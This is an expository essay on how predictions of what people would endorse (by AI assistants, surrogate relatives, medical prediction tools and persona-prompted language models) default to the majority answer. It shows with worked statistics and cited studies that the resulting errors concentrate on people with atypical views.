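# Unequal errors in predicting what people would endorse

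## What it means to predict a person's endorsement and to be wrong

Preference prediction means estimating what a person would choose or approve when asking them is impossible or impractical. Relatives do this for unconscious patients, and software now does it for its users. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and the errors tend to affect people with uncommon views or backgrounds more, because predictions based on little information about a person rely on what most people would say.

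Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a seat on tonight's domestic flight, then boards a train with no signal. One seat remains, the airline will hold it for ten minutes, and the booking service asks for a passport number, which a domestic flight doesn't normally require. The assistant has the number on file but can't reach the user in time to ask whether to share it. Most users would probably agree, but this one might not. The example is invented, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a faulty or deceptive travel tool asks for passport numbers the trip does not need. It also notes that some users would rather type in their departure city than let an agent infer it from the phone's GPS.

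The assistant has to predict the user's *endorsement*, meaning the approval she would give to the action as her own, either now or on reflection. It makes a *false imputation* when it attributes to her an answer, view or choice that is not hers. In a *false endorsement*, the assistant predicts that she would agree when she would refuse, so it sends out her passport number and cannot take it back. In a *missed endorsement*, it predicts that she would refuse when she would agree, and she loses the seat because it withheld a number she would have given to anyone.

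Researchers have found errors in both directions. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compares 14,682 decisions about app permissions, collected from 307 smartphone users, with the decisions of language models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, allowed what the user had denied in 16% of cases and denied what the user had allowed in 17%. When the researchers gave it a short statement of each user's privacy preferences, the wrong permissions fell to 10% and the wrong refusals rose to 19%. The best of six models matched the majority's decision on 86% of the tasks, but one model's agreement with individual users ranged from 27% to 91%.

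Correctly predicting that a user would approve of an action does not give an assistant permission to take it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) treats an assistant as a delegate with a defined scope, and counts any step outside that scope as a transgression whether or not harm follows.

### The kinds of predictor

The oldest predictor is a relative, who guesses from knowing the person for a long time. A statistical table gives the most common answer among people of the same age, sex or diagnosis. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports what relatives think of algorithms that medical researchers have proposed for a similar job. In *persona prompting*, someone gives a language model a description of a person or group and asks it to answer as that person or group would. A *digital twin* is a language model that uses one real person's record and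 earlier answers to predict their further answers. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to score how much people would prefer a new response.

Any of these can make a *majority default*, which means predicting the most common answer when too little is known about a person. A table does this by design, while a relative may do it without noticing.

### Why a recorded answer is only a proxy

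Philosophers of autonomy have long disagreed about what makes a motive someone's own. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, lists the usual candidates: the person wants to have the desire that moves her, or takes it as a reason for acting, or is at least not alienated from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt's early work appeals to such higher-order desires, Gary Watson to a judgment that the action makes sense in terms of one's values, and Michael Bratman to a fit with one's policies. These criteria can conflict in the passport case, where a tired traveller may want to say yes, and be content with that desire, while holding a settled policy of never giving out documents that nobody needs.

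When a person gives her approval also matters. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a hypothetical woman raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men, who sincerely judges that her life is a good one. A predictor that reproduced her answers would be right about what she endorses now, but it might be wrong about what she would endorse after examining the values behind those answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formally defines reflective endorsement of a course of events as the degree to which the person, looking back, still supports it, judged by her preferences at a chosen later time, so the result depends on which time one picks.

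Most of the evidence on prediction concerns answers to survey questions and choices between two texts, which are much easier to collect than endorsements. In medicine this substitution is unavoidable, because nobody can find out what an unconscious patient wants at that moment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that most studies instead ask patients about hypothetical illnesses and ask relatives to guess the answers. The review it cites pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives.

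Answers of this kind can change when the question is repeated. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six scenarios in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6–20% of the time, more often when the comparison was hard. Some of that is fatigue or inattention. Some may be a real change of mind after more thought, which a predictor of reflective endorsement should follow, but a record of choices alone does not separate the two. Some people may also have had no settled preference to record. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people form their preferences in new contexts by reflecting, so a quick question reaches them before they have formed one.

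A choice between two texts can be even flimsier. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote reasons in favour of the rejected response. Reward models learn from this kind of judgment, though the study was small and participants had little at stake in the unfamiliar texts, so the result doesn't justify concluding that people have no preferences about AI responses.

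People also misjudge their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted help, but urgency barely correlated with their choices. The effort a task would take, which they ranked lower, had a correlation of about 0.6 with their choices, so a predictor based on their stated reasons would differ from one based on their behavior.

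The permissions study gives the most direct evidence of what happens when people reconsider. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of the model's decisions with its reasons. Users accepted the model's decision in 49% of the 611 cases where they had disagreed with it about granting access. They accepted about 60% of the model's refusals when they had first allowed access, but 27% of its approvals when they had first refused. Some of these users had probably overlooked what the app did and were glad of the correction. Others may simply have yielded to the model's argument, which was the only one on the screen. It is therefore hard to say whether the first answer or the revised one is what a user endorses.

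When a study counts errors, it counts predictions that don't match a person's recorded answer. Only some of these will also differ from what the person endorses, and a high rate of matches does not establish that people endorse what was predicted.

### Three senses of "atypical"

Someone may be unusual because she belongs to a small demographic group, holds a rare view, or differs from most members of her own group. Discussions of bias often treat these as the same, but they do not always occur together.

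Belonging to a small group, holding a rare view and disagreeing with one's own group are three different things. Jehovah's Witnesses are a small religious group whose teaching forbids blood transfusion. A Witness who prefers a window seat belongs to a small group, but her preference is common among Witnesses and everyone else. A Witness who would refuse blood holds a view that is rare in the population but normal in her group. A Witness who would accept blood agrees with most of the population but not with her group, so a prediction based only on her religion will be wrong. A patient from the country's largest religious and ethnic groups who would refuse blood because he fears infection holds a rare view and differs from his group, but belongs to no minority. A voter for one of two large parties who sides with the other party on gun registration belongs to a large group and holds a common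 view, but a prediction based on her party will still be wrong.

Arithmetic limits these combinations. If 3% of a population hold a view, any group in which more than half hold it must be less than 6% of that population. So a person with a rare view either belongs to a fairly small group in which most people share it or differs from most of her group on it.

From here on, an *atypical person* is someone whose answer is uncommon in the population or in her own group. Belonging to a demographic minority is neither necessary nor sufficient for being atypical.

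### How studies score a predictor

The simplest measure is the share of answers predicted correctly, but it is only informative when compared with a baseline. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested predictions on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing matched 35% of answers. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone, which uses no information about any individual, matched 59.3%.

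For answers on a scale, a near miss should count for more than a wild one. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use

accuracy = 1 − (mean distance between predicted and actual answer ÷ range of the scale).

On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Weak predictors look better on this measure than they are. Random answers scored 0.629 across the outcomes in the study. A predictor that answered 4 for everybody could never score below 0.5, and it would score that low only for people who answered 1 or 7.

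Some predictors give a probability instead of an answer. These are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over cases. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% yes scores 0.01 if the person says yes and 0.81 if she says no. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. A predictor can do well on both measures without being able to tell one person from another. If nine people in ten would agree to something, a predictor that assigns everyone 90% is perfectly calibrated and has a respectable average Brier score of 0.09.

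Correlation across people addresses that weakness. For a given question, it measures whether people who score higher also receive higher predictions. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference from accuracy with two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A predictor that uses only their demographics predicts 3 for both. One with more information predicts 3 and 5. Both predictors are off by one point on average, so they are equally accurate, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. Some studies instead correlate one person's answers with the predictions across many questions. That correlation can be much higher, because even predicting the same answers for everyone captures which statements nearly everyone accepts.

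People do not always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a predictor's accuracy by the person's consistency when asked again. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) explain in *Synthetic Personalities* that a score of 1.0 means the predictor matches the person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated 79.5% of their answers. Giving everyone the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, so its normalised score is about 0.75 (59.3 divided by 79.5). A normalised score in the 0.70s can therefore come from a predictor that uses no information about the individual.

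Predictions can be more accurate than this retest figure, even though people call it a ceiling. Someone who says yes on a random 80% of occasions gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but always predicting yes is right 80% of the time. Consistency also differed by 5.2 percentage points between the most and least consistent ideological groups in the same study, so some of any raw gap in accuracy may reflect less consistent answers. Dividing accuracy by consistency corrects for this, but it may treat real changes of mind as noise.

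None of these averages shows whose views are predicted wrongly. Suppose 1,000 people face a yes-or-no question and 900 of them would say yes.

| What the person would say | People | Predicted yes | Predicted no | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 900 | 880 | 20 | 98% |
| No | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 91% |

The predictor is 91% accurate, but it wrongly predicts yes for 70% of the people who would refuse. It predicts yes for 950 people, and only 70 of them, about 7%, would refuse, so an operator could fairly call its yes predictions reliable. But only 100 people would refuse in total, so those 70 are most of them. The majority default, which predicts yes for everyone, would be 90% accurate here and wrong about every person who would refuse.

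*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a similar case with real people. Relatives predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a hypothetical stroke, and 96% of the 200 predictions were right. But five of the patients would have refused the drug, and relatives wrongly predicted that four of them would accept it. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18. Five patients are far too few to estimate how often relatives miss a refusal, but they are enough to show that the 96% is a poor guide to how well relatives predicted refusals.

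An *error budget* is the rate of false imputations that a system may act on, and somebody has to choose both the rate and the people over whom to average it. *Abstention* means declining to act on a prediction, and either asking the person or leaving the matter alone. The permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions, but acting only on those left other requests undecided. Abstention of this kind helps an atypical person only if the predictor has low confidence in its predictions about her in particular. It can also do the same harm as a missed endorsement. The traveller on the train has no signal, so the assistant can only leave the matter alone, and if she would have said yes, she loses the seat.

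## Predicting the most common answer, with evidence from medicine

Even a well-designed predictor can be wrong about most of the people who would refuse. If its designers want to minimize total errors and have little information about each person, their best option is often to predict the majority's answer for everyone. All of the errors then affect people in the minority.

### Why the fewest errors can be the most unequal

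Suppose 80 out of 100 people would say yes to a request and 20 would say no. The predictor has one personal cue for each person, such as a remark in an old email or a choice she made last year. The cue is right 75% of the time, whether the person would say yes or no.

| | "Yes" cue | "No" cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would say yes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Would say no | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Everyone | 65 | 35 | 100 |

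Of the 35 people with a "no" cue, 20 would say yes and 15 would say no. Although the cue is right three times out of four, most people with a "no" cue would still say yes because yes-sayers outnumber no-sayers four to one. The best guess for these 35 people is therefore yes, as it is for the other 65. So the predictor with the fewest errors predicts yes for all 100 people, regardless of the cue. Its 20 errors are all false endorsements, one for each person who would refuse.

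A predictor that followed the cue would be wrong about 20 of the 80 and 5 of the 20, which is 25% of each group. A designer who compares the two predictors on accuracy alone will choose the majority default, which is right 80% of the time rather than 75%. For a person who would refuse, that choice lowers the chance of a correct prediction from 75% to zero.

The cue is worth following only if it is right more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, 16 people with a "no" cue would say yes and 16 would say no, so either guess does equally well. At 81%, following the cue produces 19 errors, compared with 20 from always guessing yes. Overall accuracy rises by only one percentage point, but the chance of misreading someone who would refuse falls from 100% to 19%, while the chance of misreading someone who would agree rises from zero to 19%.

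### The formula behind the example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Let p be the share of people who would say yes and a the accuracy of the cue. Then

P(yes, given a "no" cue) = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

In the example this is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.15), or about 57%. A predictor that minimises errors switches to "no" only when this figure drops below 50%, which happens when a is greater than p, meaning that the cue is right more often than the majority default. The rarer a view is, the more accurate the cue must be to change the prediction. If 5% of people hold the view, the cue must be more than 95% accurate, and if 1% hold it, more than 99%.

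Several weak cues can add up to a strong one. The odds of yes start at 80 to 20, or 4. Each "no" cue that is right 75% of the time multiplies the odds by one third. One such cue lowers them to 4/3, which still favours yes, and two lower them to 4/9, which favours no. With two cues for each person, the best predictor therefore predicts no only when both cues point to no. It misreads about 9 of the 20 people who would refuse and 5 of the 80 who would agree, roughly 14 errors in all. There are fewer errors in total and the gap between the groups is smaller, but someone who would refuse is still seven times as likely to be misread. The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent, and two remarks in the same email are unlikely to be.

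Group membership is a cue like any other. Suppose 15 of the 100 people belong to a small group in which 12 would refuse, and the other 85 include the remaining 8 refusers. Predicting each group's majority answer makes 11 errors, compared with 20 from predicting yes for everyone. The predictions become correct for the 12 refusers in the small group and stay wrong for the 8 in the large group. They become wrong for the 3 people in the small group who would say yes, because of their group. If only 6 of the 15 would refuse, group membership would still help predict people's answers, since that is twice the refusal rate in the whole population, but the best guess for the small group would still be yes and no prediction would change.

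Some of this unfairness comes from requiring the predictor to answer only yes or no. A calibrated predictor would estimate a 57% chance of saying yes for each of the 35 people with a "no" cue, and an operator who saw that number might ask them before acting. If the software reports only "yes", the operator can't see how uncertain the prediction is.

### Answers on a scale

Many questions ask how much someone agrees, on a scale of 1 to 7 for example. Here the majority default becomes a pull toward the average. Suppose people's true positions vary around an average m with variance T, and the predictor has an estimate x of a person's position whose random error has variance S. If both follow a bell curve, the guess with the smallest average squared error is

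guess = m + w(x − m), where w = T ÷ (T + S)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The weight w is close to 1 when the information about a person is good and close to 0 when it is poor. For someone whose true position is t, the random errors cancel out over many guesses, and the average guess is m + w(t − m). It therefore falls short of her position by

(1 − w) × (t − m)

which is proportional to her distance from the average. If the average is 4 and w is 0.5, the guess for someone at 5 will average 4.5, half a point short. For someone at 7 it will average 5.5, a point and a half short.

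Most people benefit from shrinkage. If T and S are both 1, the raw estimate x gives everyone an expected squared error of 1, and shrinkage lowers the population average to 0.5. But for a person at distance d from the average, the expected squared error under shrinkage is 0.25 + 0.25d², which exceeds 1 when d is more than about 1.7. On a bell curve, about 92% of people are closer to the average than that and get better predictions. The other 8% get worse ones, including the person at 7, whose expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

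The predictions also vary less than the people do. Their standard deviation is the true one multiplied by the square root of w, or about 71% of it here. This is a form of *flattening*, which makes differences between people or groups appear smaller than they are. Researchers have since measured it in digital twins.

### Treatment choices for patients who cannot speak

Medicine is the clearest real case, because doctors often have to act on a prediction of what a patient would want when the patient can't be asked. Most US states direct them to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. In the 16 studies of hypothetical illnesses mentioned earlier, which covered 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time.

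Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, compared surrogates with the majority default, which predicts the most common choice for every patient. They asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, and the surrogates those patients had chosen, about four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. The surrogates were no more accurate than the default, and neither a written advance directive nor an earlier conversation about treatment made them more accurate. The abstract compares only overall accuracy, so it does not show how many patients chose differently from the majority or whether such patients were more common in some groups.

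A two-year follow-up strengthened the case for predicting the most common answer. In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) asked healthy outpatients the same kind of questions three times and built a model from their most common answers. Both the original model and an updated one were more accurate than surrogates who made their predictions at the same time. Adding the patient's age, gender and whether they had planned for future care did not change that advantage. The abstract again gives no error rates for different kinds of patient.

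The model began with 27 items, but after two years 4 of them no longer met the threshold for inclusion and 5 new ones did. Every change in the most common preferences was toward refusing treatment. If the majority moves from accepting a treatment to refusing it, an updated model will make the wrong prediction for a patient who has wanted the treatment all along, although its earlier prediction for her was correct. An outdated model will instead make wrong predictions for the people who changed their minds.

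### A rule based on opinion surveys

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a different kind of predictor, a "population-based treatment indicator" that applied one rule to everybody. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it if she had a greater than 99% chance of permanently losing that ability. They based the rule on surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

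On scenarios taken from the earlier studies, the indicator was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%, both well above the 68% in the full review. The authors suspect that the scenarios they could use were easier than the rest, since many concerned the patient's current health or familiar situations such as coma and CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the attempt to restart a stopped heart). Some scenarios described the chance of recovery only in words such as "unlikely", so the authors had to decide what the rule implied in those cases.

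The indicator makes the same prediction for every patient in a scenario, so its accuracy there is the share of patients who gave the predicted answer. An accuracy of 78.5% means that 21.5% of the answers were in the minority, and the indicator got all of them wrong. Surrogates made about the same number of errors, but their errors may have been spread differently across patients. A wife who knows that her husband wants every possible treatment can report this even when he is in a coma, whereas the indicator always predicts refusal in that scenario. We can't tell from the averages whether the surrogates in these studies caught such cases. The relatives in the stroke study described earlier missed four refusals out of five, which is a reason to doubt that these surrogates did.

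In the 80/20 example, the minority suffers false endorsements. Most people would refuse treatment if they were in a coma with no prospect of recovery, so there the minority suffers missed endorsements, and a patient who wanted to be kept alive may die. Shalowitz and his co-authors acknowledge that their indicator fails to identify these patients. Their data described the American public as a whole, so they could not adjust for age, gender, or the cultural and religious groups whose preferences differ systematically from the average.

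They expected better data to help. As a hypothetical example, they imagined a finding that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. A doctor who relied on that figure would still be wrong about one in ten of these men.

### Newer predictors

More recent work has used machine learning to look for patterns that a fixed rule would miss. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third used richer information on the person's preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' partners did. The best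 model's accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of testing on people left out of its training data.

The best model's score of 70.6% seems to be roughly 5 to 12 percentage points higher than predicting CPR for everyone would achieve. That range comes from two other analyses of Swiss participants in the same survey, and the comparison is rough because the samples are not identical. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* found that 58.6% of respondents wanted CPR, while *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which weighted its results, found that 65.2% did.

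The abstract does not report accuracy by age, sex or religion, or for the people who would refuse CPR. An overall accuracy of 70.6% is compatible with very different error rates among those who would refuse. If 65 people in 100 want CPR, a predictor with that accuracy makes about 29 errors. The 35 people who would refuse could account for none of those errors or all of them. If they account for all of them, the predictor is wrong about more than 80% of the people who would refuse.

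According to a summary by the podcast Code & Cure, basic details such as age and sex predicted the choice better than personal values or medical history did. A podcast is weak evidence for a technical result, but if the summary is right, two women of the same age would tend to get similar predictions even when they disagree about CPR.

Other end-of-life choices are more lopsided. In the first of the two Swiss analyses, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if it carried a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A predictor with no personal information could be correct for 92% of people by always predicting that they would forgo it. By the formula above, a predictor that minimises errors would follow a single cue that someone wants the treatment only if the cue were more than 92% accurate.

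Language models have reached similar accuracy from a few of a patient's own answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 sample answers, and it correctly predicted further choices between treatments about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that results of around 70% came from homogeneous preference data, and that it remains unclear whether the models can predict individual choices when preferences vary. When patients mostly want the same things, a model that learns the common pattern will do well for nearly all of them, and the test will include few atypical patients whose choices it could get wrong.

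A predictor given personal information may not use it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models examples of a person's own choices about allocating kidneys, but this did little or nothing to systematically improve their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted separately to each person, on the same 20 examples, reached 82% in one version of the task and 76% in another. The examples therefore held enough information to tell people apart, but the language models failed to extract it.

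Several of the bioethicists behind the older proposals now want to build a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model trained on a patient's own writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that a detailed prototype of their design is not yet finished and formally tested. They consider the Swiss model an encouraging early version and note that its developers, Starke and Jox, had been critics of the idea. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, gives a figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but not the number of participants or the score from predicting the most common answer to each of the same questions. On the Swiss question about mental incapacity, 86.7% would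 be worse than predicting refusal for everyone.

### How preferences differ between groups

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists the characteristics that earlier research had linked to patients' treatment preferences: age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, place of residence, education, occupation and religion. Such a link changes a prediction only if it moves a group across the 50% line, as in the example of the 15 people.

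*Content analysis of Advance Directives completed by patients with advanced cancer* has figures from six European countries that show this failing to happen. The patients recorded whether they wanted CPR if their doctor considered it medically appropriate.

| Country | Patients | Wanted CPR | Did not want CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 19 | 17 (89.5%) | 2 (10.5%) |
| Denmark | 13 | 10 (76.9%) | 3 (23.1%) |
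| United Kingdom | 12 | 7 (58.3%) | 5 (41.7%) |
| Netherlands | 35 | 20 (57.1%) | 14 (40%) |
| Belgium | 21 | 11 (52.4%) | 9 (42.9%) |
| Slovenia | 25 | 13 (52%) | 7 (28%) |

In every country more patients wanted CPR than refused it, so a predictor that used each patient's country would make the same predictions as one that didn't. Both would be wrong about roughly one Italian in ten and more than four Belgians in ten, predicting that they wanted CPR when they didn't. These samples are tiny, and the percentages could easily shift in a larger study. But the pattern can arise without anyone building a prejudice into the predictor, because the error rate is higher wherever more people disagree with the overall majority.

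There is less evidence on race, and it is harder to interpret. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues cite research in which African Americans and white women preferred aggressive care at the end of life, partly because they did not trust medical staff to do everything possible for them. If 40% of some group wanted treatment in a permanent coma (an invented figure), the 2007 indicator would be wrong about 40% of that group, compared with about 25% of the general population.

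It is also unclear what a correct prediction would be for someone whose preference comes from mistrust. She does want the treatment now, but she might endorse something else if she had doctors she had reason to trust. A model trained on recorded choices would learn only her current preference.

The majority's answer may also rest on mistaken beliefs about the treatment. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents in the analysis of survival rates knew that a 70-year-old is very unlikely to survive CPR performed outside a hospital. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for social, regional and health factors. This association may not be causal, since people who already dislike the idea of CPR may be more likely to read about it. Still, some of the majority might change their answer if they learned the odds. If so, defaulting to the majority's answer would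 be wrong for well-informed people who refuse CPR, and it would also attribute to others a choice they would not endorse on reflection.

### Nobody has reported who was misread

The 2007 paper and the abstracts of the two American outpatient studies and the Swiss study do not give error rates by race, religion or age. They also do not give separate rates for patients who would accept treatment and patients who would refuse it. This second omission matters less for the two predictors that gave everyone the same answer in a given scenario, because they were wrong about exactly the patients who disagreed with that answer. The same reasoning does not apply to surrogates or the Swiss models.

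Supporters of these tools have been fairly open about this limitation. Funer and Hempeler quote the original proposal for a patient preference predictor as claiming that the tool would be at least as accurate as surrogates for an "average person". *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* says that group-based predictions will help surrogates match a patient's wishes provided those wishes are "not too idiosyncratic". Some critics raise a separate objection, that using group statistics to predict a patient's choice fails to respect her even when the prediction is correct.

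The issue came up when Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Fourteen of the interviewees were African American. Twenty-one of the 26 would support using a predictor if it improved accuracy. The abstract lists bias against minority groups among the major themes, but according to the paper itself, only one participant raised it. That person's first reaction was "an algorithm, yikes!", followed by the worry that algorithms can be discriminatory. More participants feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny patients expensive care. A convenience sample of 26 can't show how common the concern about bias is.

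Howard and colleagues warn that a predictor built mainly on the views of majority populations might be inaccurate for others. They suggest involving all groups in its development and perhaps setting up an independent board to oversee it. They also discuss using the prediction as a "soft" default, which doctors would follow unless the surrogate objects. This works for an atypical patient only if the surrogate knows that the patient is atypical and is confident enough to contradict the software. Funer and Hempeler describe another proposal, under which an algorithm would decide when no legally authorised surrogate exists, so nobody would have the standing to object on behalf of an atypical patient.

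Researchers who predict medical outcomes have published the kind of breakdown that is missing here. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* examined a model that predicts whether patients will die in hospital. Before any correction, the model's predictions were wrong for 12% of patients who survived, 39% of those who died, and 50% of Black patients who died. These figures don't transfer to treatment choices, because death is not a preference. But they show that errors can be concentrated among people who belong to a particular group and also have the rarer outcome.

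Small numbers make such checks difficult. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit at Stanford of a model that selects hospital patients for advance care planning, the process of discussing and recording wishes about future treatment. The auditors compared the model's selections with clinicians' judgments for 225 patients. Clinicians agreed with 80% of the selections overall, but with only 29% for Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was listed as "Other". Many other comparisons were inconclusive because they included fewer than ten patients. The outpatient study from 2000 would have had the same problem. A group that made up 5% of its 401 patients would have had 20 members, and if a fifth of them held an unusual view, researchers would have had only four people from whom to estimate an error rate. Researchers who want to know how often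 a predictor is wrong about such people will have to recruit them deliberately.

Using a predictor in hospitals would not fill the gap by itself. Earp and colleagues explain that a patient who dies after doctors withhold treatment can never confirm or deny the prediction, and that one who recovers may have been changed by the experience. Besides using the usual hypothetical scenarios, they recommend following patients who are close to losing capacity, where possible, and comparing predictions with what the patients wanted shortly before losing it and shortly after regaining it. The later comparison will include only survivors, so it will usually miss patients whom the predictor wrongly expected to refuse treatment, while those it wrongly expected to accept may survive to report the error.

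## Language models told only what group a person belongs to

With a language model, anyone can make group-based predictions without first surveying the group. Developers train these models on vast amounts of online text in which many kinds of people state their opinions, so a researcher can describe a person and ask the model how that person would answer. In this kind of persona prompting, the model receives roughly the information a statistical table would use, such as age, sex, religion or party, and far less than if it were also given the person's earlier answers.

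### From a description to an answer

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) described group membership to the model in three ways: a survey question about it with the answer filled in, a short reply to a biographical question, and an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. Researchers then read the model's answer by looking at the probability it assigns to each option, by collecting and counting many separate answers, or by asking it directly what percentage of the group would choose each option.

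Whichever way they choose, they end up with a predicted distribution of answers to compare with the real one. Most of them use the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how many people's answers would have to change, and by how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with K options in order,

distance = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|) ÷ (K − 1), with k = K

where P₁ is the share of the group that chose the first option, P₂ the share that chose one of the first two, and so on, and the Qs are the predicted shares. Suppose half a group say they are "very happy" and half "quite happy", on a scale with four options. A model that predicts "quite happy" for all of them is off by 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. One that predicts "not at all happy" is off by 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83.

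A model can predict a group's overall split exactly and still be wrong about individual members. Suppose 70% of a group would agree to something and the model predicts exactly that. If an assistant acting for individual members always follows the majority, it is wrong about all of the 30% who would refuse. If it instead picks answers at random in the predicted proportions, it is wrong, on average, about 70% of those who would refuse and 30% of those who would agree. Total errors rise from 30 to 42 in every 100, though they no longer all fall on those who would refuse.

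### The early finding: some groups fit better than others

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of 60 groups of Americans with those of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation. They scored similarity as one minus the distance above, averaged over questions. When given no description of a person, every model was further from the American public as a whole than any of the 60 groups. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

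The models also matched some groups better than others. The table gives the scores by political ideology for two OpenAI models. The company trained davinci only on internet text and adjusted text-davinci-003 using people's judgments of its responses.

| Model | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
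| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

The adjusted model fitted liberals better than it fitted other groups, but it fitted them worse than davinci did. Real liberals were more divided than the adjusted model predicted. For most questions, it put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, and it gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%.

Every model fitted some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI reported almost no raters over 65 in a description of its training method. Santurkar and colleagues note this but can't confirm that a lack of older raters caused the poor fit for that age group, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models.

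Telling a model which group to imitate helped only a little. The researchers tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and, for each question, kept whichever of three descriptions of the group worked best, which favors the method. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

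### Favoured groups, or a model's own average?

These results could mean that models consistently predict certain groups' views more accurately, because of who wrote the training text and who rated the responses. If so, models would misjudge the same people on most questions. They might be wrong about an elderly, devout conservative's views on taxes, medicine and privacy, and developers could reduce these errors by recruiting more raters like her.

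The 2023 results contained some evidence against this reading. For each model, Santurkar and colleagues identified the group it matched best overall, then measured the share of 23 topics on which that group was also the best match. Averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, that share ranged from 39% to 62% across the models. Even text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall, was closest to conservatives on religion.

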